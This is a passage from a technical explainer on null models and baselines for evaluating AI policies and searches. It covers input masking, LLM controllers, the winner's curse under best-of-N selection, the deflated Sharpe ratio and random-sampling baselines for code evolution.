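|---|---|---|
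| Learned policy | 0.0407 | 28.0 |
| Learned policy, current masked | 0.0407 | 28.0 |
| Always LL | 0.0407 | 28.0 |
| Random pulses | 0.0401 | 17.0 |
| Planner that assumes a perfect apparatus | 0.0370 | 9.1 |

The learned policy beats the planner by 0.0037. Always choosing LL gives the same gain, so adapting to the cell doesn't explain the lead. Even random pulses beat the planner by 0.0031. The LL protocol also records for about three times as long as the planner's protocols, which may explain part of the lead.

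This result is limited to one apparatus and to policies trained for only 40 episodes each after a short warm-up. A better-trained policy might have learned to use the current. The task also had no condition in which feedback clearly should help, so Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju built a second task that had one.

The second task has four hypotheses about the channels, divided between two regimes that call for different second pulses. Every controller applies the same first pulse and then chooses one of four others. All the pulses last 30 milliseconds, so every controller has the same recording time. The score is the remaining uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so lower is better. It would be about 1.39 nats if all four hypotheses were still equally likely.

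| Controller | Normal noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed second pulse | 0.2844 | 0.5366 |
| Learned policies | 0.1992 | 0.4887–0.4912 |
| Learned policies, current masked | 0.2844 | 0.5366 |
| Bayesian controller | 0.1992 | 0.4887 |

At normal noise, all four learned policies use the first measurement and benefit from it. They chose one pulse in all 100 runs from the first regime and another in all 100 runs from the second. With the current masked, they always chose the same pulse as the fixed protocol and lost their whole advantage of 0.0852 nats (95% interval 0.0632 to 0.1086).

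However, the learned policies only tied the Bayesian controller, which has the correct model of the experiment and picks the pulse with the lowest expected uncertainty. A simpler rule chooses one pulse if the average first current is above 537.7 picoamperes and the other if it is below. On 200 new runs, it always made the same choice as all four policies. The improvement on a prediction task kept out of training was only about 0.0000047 nats per sample. Feedback was useful in the second task, but reinforcement learning had no advantage over a single threshold.

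Whether a policy uses feedback is therefore a separate question from how good its protocol is. In the first task, the policies found the best of the four protocols for the training cell without using feedback. A policy could also react to every measurement and still choose worse pulses than a fixed protocol. Masking would show that the policy reacts, but only comparing scores would show that it does worse.

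### Testing one input at a time

A policy may use one of its inputs and ignore another. LIBERO is a benchmark for robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0.0% after changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. It also reports that the models' outputs stayed the same when meaningless text replaced the instruction. This is more direct evidence that the models ignored the instruction than the drop in scores, which could just mean that they generalize badly.

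*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar test that replaced every instruction with "do something". One policy still succeeded on 96.2% of the tasks in LIBERO-Object but only 5.4% of those in LIBERO-Goal, probably because the Goal tasks share a scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do, whereas the scene in an Object task is enough to identify the task. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models told to handle a different object in the same scene kept carrying out the original task. These policies do respond to the camera, so masking all inputs together would not have revealed the problem.

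Shuffling can mislead too, because a policy might react to any rearrangement of its inputs. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with a placebo. The language model GPT-6 Astra was given a record of 24 past choices among four strategies, with the score of each choice, and asked to choose again. Swapping the scores between strategies changed about 81% of its decisions, after a correction for random variation between identical requests. Moving each strategy together with its score to a new place in the record changed none. The model's choices therefore depended on which strategy had earned which score, not on the order of the record.

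### LoopArena and the controller that always says proceed

Some developers now use one language model to direct another through a long programming job. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this direction helps. A "Worker" model writes the code. After each round, a "Controller" model receives a summary of progress and either tells the Worker what to do next or ends the job. Every run of the main experiment used the same Worker, so the comparison concerns the Controller.

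The benchmark has two null policies. With no control, the Worker receives the task once and works alone. With fixed control, a simple program restates the original goal after every round and tells the Worker to proceed, whatever has happened, until the Worker declares the job complete. The Worker attempted each of 80 tasks from three existing benchmarks three times under each arrangement.

| Controller | Success | SlopCodeBench (63 runs) | BeyondSWE (87 runs) | LoopsBench (90 runs) | Cost per run |
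|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 27.50% | 5 | 21 | 40 | $2.61 |
| Fixed control | 31.25% | 3 | 19 | 53 | $9.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.25% | 16 | 19 | 52 | $34.68 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.17% | 6 | 19 | 57 | $12.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.75% | 10 | 22 | 49 | $20.63 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.75% | 5 | 20 | 56 | $11.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.33% | 6 | 19 | 43 | $32.66 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.17% | 0 | 17 | 41 | $11.97 |

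GPT-5.5 beats having no control by 8.75 percentage points, but fixed control accounts for 3.75 of those points. Two of the six Controllers did worse than fixed control. GLM 5.2 did worse than no control, partly because it often reached its output limit before giving a usable instruction.

GPT-5.5's remaining 5-point lead is 12 successes in 240 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a rough standard error of about 4.3 points, so chance could explain the lead. The lead comes entirely from SlopCodeBench, where GPT-5.5 succeeded 16 times and fixed control 3 times. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, though it involves only 21 tasks. On the other two benchmarks combined, GPT-5.5 had one fewer success than fixed control.

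Fixed control removes the Controller's response to evidence, but it doesn't equalize the amount of work. The Worker averaged 136 turns with no control, 211 with fixed control and 356 under GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-5.5's lead may come from the extra turns. A more direct test would be to give the Controller progress reports from a different job and check whether the success rate falls.

### When a fixed sequence is good enough

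If the value of feedback is zero, even a perfect policy can only tie with the best fixed sequence. A tie in that case doesn't mean the policy is flawed, though the fixed sequence may be preferable in practice because it needs no sensors.

In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained policies to raise or lower the drag on a physical cylinder in flowing water by spinning it in response to real-time measurements of the flow. The policies raised drag by 25.5% and lowered it by 32.4%. When they replayed the recorded actions without any observations, drag rose by 23.2% and fell by 32.1%. Simple periodic rotations, known from decades-old experiments, did about as well.

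The policies still needed the flow measurements during training to learn one of the two goals. Policies trained without them learned to lower drag by 31.4%, but none learned to raise it, and the average increase was only 1.8%. Observations can therefore be necessary for finding a good sequence of actions even when they add little to carrying it out. To test their role in training, an evaluator has to retrain the policy without them, because masking them in the finished policy only tests how much it uses them after training.

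A tie also applies only to the conditions tested. Terpin and D'Andrea let the water settle for a minute before each run, so every replay began in much the same flow. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), a replay that started from a different random state of a turbulent flow lost most of the benefit. That policy had adjusted its actions to the flow it was in. The failed replay doesn't rule out a different fixed sequence, perhaps a periodic one, that would work from any starting state.

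## How large a gain does selection produce by chance?

Developers usually try many prompts, settings or trained versions of a policy and report the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck, because a candidate that happened to do well on the test is more likely to come first. In the null model for selection, all candidates are equally good, so any gain from choosing among them is due to chance.

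### The best of N equally good candidates

Suppose N candidates all have the same true ability μ, and their measured scores are normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ. Each score then equals μ + σZ, where Z is a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that one such number is at most x. If the candidates' luck is independent, the probability that all N numbers are at most x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(x)ᴺ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest number, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

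κ(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the normal bell curve. The expected score of the best candidate is μ + σκ(N), so selection adds σκ(N) by chance. κ is 0 for one candidate and 0.56 for two.

A computer can evaluate the integral, but a common approximation is

κ(N) ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 100 candidates it gives 2.53, and the exact value is 2.51. A shorter formula, √(2 ln N), is much too high for small searches. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the correct value is 1.03.

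Suppose the test has 100 tasks and every candidate passes each task independently with probability 0.5. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and it falls to 2.5 points with 400 tasks.

| Candidates tried | κ(N) | Chance gain, 100 tasks | Chance gain, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
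| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 8.1 |

A developer who tests 100 candidates on 100 tasks, each candidate with a true pass rate of 50%, should expect the best to score about 62.5%. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds less than 4 points.

The normal approximation works well for a hundred tasks with a pass rate near 50%. It is less accurate when the test has few tasks or the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%.

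The same calculation applies to the LoopArena results. If the six Controllers were equally good and the runs were independent, each success rate over 240 runs would have a standard error of about 3 points. The best of the six would then score about 1.27 × 3 = 3.8 points above their average by chance. GPT-5.5 scored 4.5 points above the average. The Controllers probably weren't all equal, since GLM 5.2 fell well below the others, but GPT-5.5's overall lead is only slightly larger than chance would produce.

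### Correlated candidates

Candidates in a real search are often variants of each other, so they tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Luck that they all share raises or lowers every score together and doesn't affect which one comes first. Only their individual luck produces a gain from selection. If ρ is the correlation between any two candidates' scores, the chance gain shrinks to

σ √(1 − ρ) κ(N)

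For example, suppose 60 of the 100 tasks turn out the same way for every candidate and only the other 40 vary independently. The correlation is then 0.6, and the best of 100 candidates gains 12.5 × √0.4, or about 7.9 points, instead of 12.5.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each rewrite's measured gain contains noise because the test is small. Between 44% and 60% of the variance of that noise was specific to the rewrite. The rest was shared by all rewrites in a round, partly because they were compared with the same current instruction. If the rewrites were equally good, this sharing would reduce the chance gain to 66–77% of its value for candidates with independent noise.

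### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. If three projects are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment.

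When the winning candidate is retested, its score falls because its ability is the same but the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over.

The score needn't fall all the way back to the average, because real candidates usually differ in ability. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation s of 5 points, and measurement noise σ is also 5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or 7.1 points, and the best of 20 is about 13.2 points above the average. The share of that lead that is real is, on average,

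h² = s² / (s² + σ²) = 25 / 50 = 0.5

On a retest, the winner should keep about 6.6 points of its lead and lose the other 6.6, so selection produced a real gain, but only half as large as the original scores suggested. If the candidates had been equally good, the apparent lead would have been 9.3 points, and all of it would have disappeared on a retest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed simulated figures affected by a programming error, confirms that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

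Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each option's lead over the average by h² before deciding or reporting. This requires estimates of s and σ. A developer can estimate σ from the number of tasks and s from how much more the scores vary than they would from noise alone.

The curse can arise even with one candidate if the developer keeps it only when it beats the current version. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise. It will usually fail the comparison, but when it passes, it appears on average to improve performance by about half a standard deviation.

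### White's reality check

Traders faced this problem long before language models, because they test thousands of trading rules on one market history. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test for whether the best of many rules really beats a benchmark such as holding the market. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each rule's average daily gain over the benchmark, and note the largest of these averages.
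2. Create an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with replacement. Draw blocks of consecutive days to preserve short-term patterns, and use the same days for every rule to preserve the correlation between rules.
3. For each rule, take its average gain in the artificial history and subtract its average gain in the real one. This removes any genuine advantage and leaves only sampling error. Note the largest result.
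4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The results form a null distribution for the best rule. The p-value is the share of them that are at least as large as the average from step 1.

This procedure, a form of bootstrap, works even when the rules are dependent or their returns aren't normally distributed, but it needs the daily results of every rule tried, including the failures. It can also be too cautious, because step 3 treats a terrible rule as if it were as good as the benchmark. Adding many bad and erratic rules therefore makes it harder for a good one to pass.

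Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) applied the test in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. They expanded a set of 26 trading rules from an earlier study to nearly 8,000 and ran them on 100 years of daily data for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies. The best rule's advantage up to 1986 survived the correction, but the rule didn't reliably beat the benchmark over the next ten years. Even when the correction rules out luck in choosing among the listed rules, the market may behave differently later.

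An evaluator can use the same procedure for agents by drawing tasks instead of days. Every candidate must be scored on the same drawn tasks, for the same reason that every trading rule must be tested on the same days.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A trader who has only summary figures can use a correction from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, so it rewards steady profits. The correction has three steps:

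1. Count the trials, N, and calculate the variance V of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Calculate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N strategies without skill would be expected to reach, SR₀ = √V κ(N), using the approximation for κ above.
3. Calculate the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds zero after allowing for this threshold:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

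SR is the winner's measured ratio and T is the number of returns. The denominator adjusts for returns that aren't normally distributed, where g₃ measures how lopsided their distribution is and g₄ measures how often extreme values occur. Traders usually require a DSR of at least 0.95. The DSR is best read as a significance level because it doesn't use a prior estimate of how common skill is.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied this correction to trading strategies from a language-model agent. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, composed 100 strategies for 453 American shares. The system automatically logged all 102 tests. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for simply holding the shares.

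With 102 trials, the threshold SR₀ was 1.21. If we ignore the small adjustment in the denominator, the calculation is (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07, where 5 is the number of years, which gives a DSR of 0.86. If this had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would have been 0 and the DSR above 0.999. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7%, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

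A strategy with a low DSR may still work. Gencay estimates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to reach ordinary statistical significance, even without correcting for selection. Short tests with many candidates will therefore reject some strategies that work.

Chance alone can set a very high threshold. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 logged trials and only 139 test days. The best of that many unskilled strategies would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of the strategies tested came close to that.

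The threshold depends on which trials the developer includes, so a search can lower it. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a follow-up by Gencay, examines agents that check this threshold while still searching. A mediocre new candidate raises N slightly, which raises κ, but it reduces the measured spread √V by more. For example, if a search has 100 trials and adds 100 more that all score exactly the average, the spread falls by 29% and κ rises by 9%, so the threshold falls by about 23% although the search has doubled in size. The paper proposes setting a minimum for V in advance, or never letting the threshold fall.

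The follow-up ran 37 searches with this kind of check, using GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In 36 of them, the system reported finding nothing it could certify. In all 16 searches without the check, it reported a strategy. On new data, none of the chosen strategies in either group had a Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero, so the check mainly changed what the system reported.

Many of the trials in these searches were near-copies. By the paper's summary estimate, 100 trials contained only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns. Another measure, the Kish size N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), typically fell between 14 and 32. Replacing N with one of these smaller numbers can give a badly wrong estimate of the gain from chance. The Kish size, for example, measures how precisely the trials estimate an average, not how high the best one will be. For 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.5, it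 is about 2. The best of two independent candidates gains 0.56 standard deviations by chance, but the best of the 100 correlated candidates gains 2.51 × √0.5, or 1.77.

### The maximum random baseline

Language models often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and the choice of examples can change their accuracy a lot. Researchers therefore try many prompts on a validation set, which contains questions reserved for choosing prompts, and report the best result. They usually compare that result with the accuracy of one random guesser, which is 50% if each question has two possible answers.

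Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should face the best of t random guessers. If a question has m possible answers, a guesser gets each one right with probability 1/m. The number of correct guesses on n questions follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability of at most k correct guesses. The probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, so the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

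(1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

where the sum runs over every k from 0 to n. This is the expected maximum again, but with exact binomial probabilities in place of the normal approximation. For 100 two-answer questions and 10 guessers it gives 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same figure.

One random guesser has a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 two-answer questions right. The chance that at least one of 20 guessers does so is 44%, and with 200 guessers it is 99.7%. A reader therefore can't interpret a best score of 60% without knowing how many prompts the researchers tried.

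Yauney and Mimno tested six compressed language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 16 multiple-choice tasks. They ran 288 experiments, one for each combination of model, task and number of examples in the prompt (one, two or four), and tried up to 200 prompts in each. The best prompt beat a single random guesser in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did no better than the maximum random baseline, which is the best score from a set of random guessers.

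The correction matters less when models do well and searches are small. Yauney and Mimno also checked published results from two other teams. In two sets of experiments with 10 prompts each, 3.3% and 6.0% of apparent successes failed to beat the stronger baseline. In a third set, with 320 prompt formats, 9.8% failed.

They then tested whether the baseline predicts performance on new questions. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task's questions and checked whether it beat random guessing on the remaining quarter. The ordinary baseline predicted this correctly 82% of the time and the maximum random baseline 79%, while always predicting success would have been right 73% of the time. The ordinary baseline made many more false positives, so the maximum random baseline is more useful for someone who wants to avoid false claims, though it also rejects more prompts that work.

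Beating the maximum random baseline shows only that the best prompt does better than guessing. Suppose a model gets about 70% of two-answer questions right with any sensible prompt. Its best prompt will easily beat that baseline on 200 questions, even if the search for prompts achieved nothing. To test the search itself, the developer should compare the best prompt's lead over the average prompt with the lead expected by chance, σ√(1 − ρ)κ(N).

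### Loops that reuse a small test

Some language-model systems improve themselves by repeatedly proposing a change, scoring it on a small test, and keeping it if the score rises. *PACE* (2026) points out that this amounts to running a long series of statistical tests on the same data. The loop can keep accepting changes because of noise, even if no real improvements exist.

Hu and Tang measured the result by scoring such loops on 600 questions not used for selection. In each round, one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote four new versions of its instructions. With a selection test of 16 questions, the loops' final scores on that test were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

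The researchers found the same problem in GEPA, a published tool that uses a language model to rewrite prompts and returns the prompt with the best validation score. The following gains come from runs with 16 validation questions.

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on validation questions | Gain on the 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, simple prompt | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
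| Classifying bank customers' requests, simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics, simple prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Classifying questions, optimized prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Classifying bank customers' requests, optimized prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The first row includes a large real improvement, so an inflated score doesn't mean the search failed. In the last two rows, GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized, and almost all of the reported gain was spurious.

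Correcting the reported score is easier than choosing a better policy. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including a standard significance test, but none beat keeping whatever scored higher. On question classification, using the significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement because it rejected too many good changes. A developer may therefore do best by choosing with the noisy score and then measuring the chosen policy separately.

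### What a fresh test set corrects

The simplest way to measure the chosen policy is to score it on tasks that the search didn't use. Its luck in the search doesn't carry over to these tasks, so its expected score equals its true ability. This works for any number of candidates and any correlation between them, and the developer doesn't need to know either.

The new test still has sampling error, so the result needs a confidence interval. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions. This removed the bias on average and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as a typical gain. The new tasks are also suitable for only one decision, because selection bias returns if the developer tests ten finalists on them and reports the best.

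A developer who can't collect new tasks can repeatedly split the existing ones, choosing the best candidate on one half and scoring it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on mathematics and law questions, using prompts tuned for eleven language models. Choosing and scoring the winner on the same questions gave results that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value.

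Only part of that difference is luck. The reference comes from a rule that spreads its choice over all the candidates, and the setting used makes their weights nearly equal. Candidates with accuracies of 35% and 25%, for example, get weights of about 52% and 48%. The reference is therefore close to the average candidate's score, so a winner that is really better will exceed it. Repeatedly choosing one winner on half the questions and scoring it on the rest gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the same-data score. This gap is probably a better estimate of the selection bias in these experiments.

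New tasks don't help if the policy has access to the answers. Gencay showed this with a strategy that could see the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the original data and 51.5 on the new data, and its DSR was 1.00. It passed both checks because its success had nothing to do with luck.

A policy with no skill can still score above zero on new tasks. An agent that does nothing would pass about 38% of new airline tasks if they resembled those in the original tau-bench. In one of Gencay's experiments, a portfolio with random weights earned 23% over nine years of new data. A fresh test can therefore confirm that a score is repeatable, but the evaluator still needs a null policy to measure how much of it requires skill.

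### When the number of candidates is unknown

Developers should report how many candidates they scored, because the same result can be strong evidence after one attempt and no evidence after 200. Few developers report this number. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with examples. Three stated that they reported the result from the best of several prompts, and only one of those three gave the number of times the validation set was used.

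The count should include every candidate whose score could have led the developer to report it, including abandoned versions and those that an automated search discarded before anyone saw them. Gencay's system makes this easy by sending every test through one program that keeps a log. The count needn't be exact, because κ grows slowly with it. For the same spread of scores, the threshold for 10,000 candidates is only about 1.5 times the threshold for 100.

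If nobody recorded how many candidates were tried, a reader can calculate how many equally good candidates it would take to produce the score by chance. Suppose a paper reports a best score of 65% on 100 tasks, and an ordinary candidate passes half of them. The lead is 15 points, or three standard deviations. The best of about 440 independent candidates would have a lead that large on average. Luck is a plausible explanation if an automated search ran overnight, but not if the developer wrote five prompts by hand. If the number of candidates could plausibly have been either large enough for luck to explain the score or too small, the reader can't tell from the original score whether the gain is real, and the developer has to test the winner on new tasks.

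## Does the search method beat random sampling on the same budget?

A fresh test can confirm that a search found a good policy, but it can't show that the search worked better than drawing candidates at random. The null model for a search keeps the same search space, proposal generator, evaluator, and budget, but the generator produces each candidate independently, without using earlier results. The developer then keeps the candidate with the highest score.

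If a random candidate reaches a target score with probability p, at least one of N independent candidates reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A search method can beat this on the same budget only if it uses the results of early candidates to generate better ones later.

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) tested how often random candidates solve standard control tasks. In one task, CartPole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers gave 10,000 small neural networks random weights and ran each 20 times without training. More than 3% solved the task. At that rate, 100 random networks have a 95% chance of including a solution, so an algorithm that usually tries several hundred networks before solving CartPole does worse than random guessing.

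### Random search before language models

The name "random search" also covers methods that learn. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies for simulated walking robots, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. At each step, their method draws N random changes δ to the weights θ. It tries adding and subtracting a small multiple ν of each change, and moves the weights towards the versions that earned more reward r:

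θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ [r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ)] δ

Here α sets the size of the move. With a few refinements, this method needed no more trial runs than the best published algorithms. On the hardest robot, a humanoid, it found policies with an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. So walking in these simulations didn't require a neural network or a complicated learning algorithm. But the method uses each round of rewards to choose the next weights, so it is a simple baseline rather than a null model. Oller and colleagues propose calling such methods "randomized search" and keeping "random search" for methods that draw every candidate from the same distribution.

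Random search also did well in neural architecture search, where a program chooses the layout of a neural network. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) note that some earlier studies had allowed random search only a few evaluations. Li and Talwalkar gave it about as much computing as DARTS, one of the best methods of the time, and stopped training unpromising networks early. On a standard image test, random search reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, another leading method. Random search and ENAS were also almost equal on a language test. DARTS still beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

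Early stopping uses partial scores to decide which networks receive more training. Those scores don't affect which network the program draws next, so the comparison still tests whether a search method proposes better networks than random sampling does.

### What independent samples from a language model test

In code evolution, a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model writes new versions from some of the earlier ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this loop to improve several mathematical records. One of its problems is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator only has to check that no circles overlap or cross the square's edge, then add up the radii.

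The null model samples many programs independently from the same language model, using the same task description, and keeps the best one. A capable model uses what it learned about geometry and optimization in every program it writes, so the samples are not completely random. If they score as well as code evolution, the language model may still explain an impressive result, but the evolutionary search does not. Comparing code evolution with programs made of random symbols would test the combined effect of the language model and the search.

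Early evidence favoured the search. In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for rules to solve problems such as packing items into bins. They compared independent samples with a very simple loop that shows the model the best rule so far, asks for another, and keeps the new rule if it scores higher. On average over four problems, the loop did better with 500 requests than the top-ranked independent samples did with up to 100,000. The comparison slightly understates how well sampling does, because it averages over a group of top samples instead of using the single best rule. But the best samples improved very little as the number of requests grew.

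### Twenty dollars per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. AlphaEvolve is closed to outsiders, so the paper tested ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, received the same task description, and had a budget of $20 per problem.

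The researchers tested two simple methods against it. Independent sampling is the null model described above. Sequential conditioned sampling works in rounds:

1. The model writes 20 programs from the task description alone.
2. For each program in the next round, the prompt also includes three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully in the previous round, with their scores.
3. After ten rounds, the process starts again from nothing.

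They also ran both methods on programming contests with hard optimization problems and on machine-learning competitions, where the comparison was with a specialized system called AIDE.

| Tasks | Rival | Limit | Independent sampling matches or beats rival | Sequential sampling matches or beats rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
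| Optimization contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sequential sampling is not a strict null model because it uses earlier results. It keeps programs that crash out of the next prompt, and the prompt shows which of the three examples scored highest. It doesn't favor high-scoring programs when choosing the examples, and it lacks the archives and separate populations that ShinkaEvolve maintains. A tie with sequential sampling therefore suggests that these features aren't needed. Testing whether earlier results help at all requires independent sampling.

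By that stricter test, code evolution does better than the paper's title suggests. On the mathematical problems, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling five times, tied twice and lost twice. Most of the wins were small, but independent sampling fell 6% short on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on this problem.

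Independent sampling also lost eight of the ten machine-learning competitions, even though Gideoni and colleagues let both simple methods repair programs that crashed. First attempts almost never ran, because the datasets contained details missing from their descriptions. The methods therefore needed error messages, so the null model in this domain includes some feedback.

These counts are uncertain because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. They had more data for independent sampling, up to 2,000 programs per problem. If c of n logged programs match the rival's score, the probability that a random set of k contains at least one of them is

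1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 10 of 2,000 programs are good enough and the budget buys 500, the probability is about 94%. This calculation averages over the luck of sampling, but a lucky or unlucky ShinkaEvolve run would still distort the comparison.

Gideoni and colleagues also showed that much depends on conditions unrelated to the search, such as the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert hints. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in three of three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. The same hints made the two simple methods' results slightly worse. The hints probably address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make, so giving every method the same prompt can still favor one of them.

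The search space mattered even more. For one inequality, all the methods lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482.

### Matching by proposals or by tokens

Studies of code evolution usually measure the budget by the number of candidate programs generated. Two methods that generate the same number can still use very different amounts of compute, because an evolutionary prompt includes the program being revised and often several others, while a prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description.

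Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used the logs of 600 runs to compare how many tokens evolutionary proposals and independent samples use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The researchers ran each of three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini throughout. A proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and method, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, a proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample.

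Oved and colleagues compared evolution with random sampling at equal token budgets. For sampling, they drew 8,000 independent programs for each task and calculated the expected best score from the number of samples each budget allowed. For evolution, they divided the budget among several runs and kept the best result, using the number of runs that did best on average. They then divided evolution's score by sampling's, so 1.00 means a tie. The ranges below cover the three methods.

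| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Broadcasting data cheaply between cloud regions | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution's lead over sampling is 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs, and sampling is slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution leads by 23% to 28%.

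Oved and colleagues conclude that the usual advantage of evolution is often an artifact of how the budget is counted. Their table supports this only modestly, because matching tokens lowers the average ratio from 1.09 to 1.07. The extra samples made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample raised the best score by less than 4% on every task, and not at all on circle packing.

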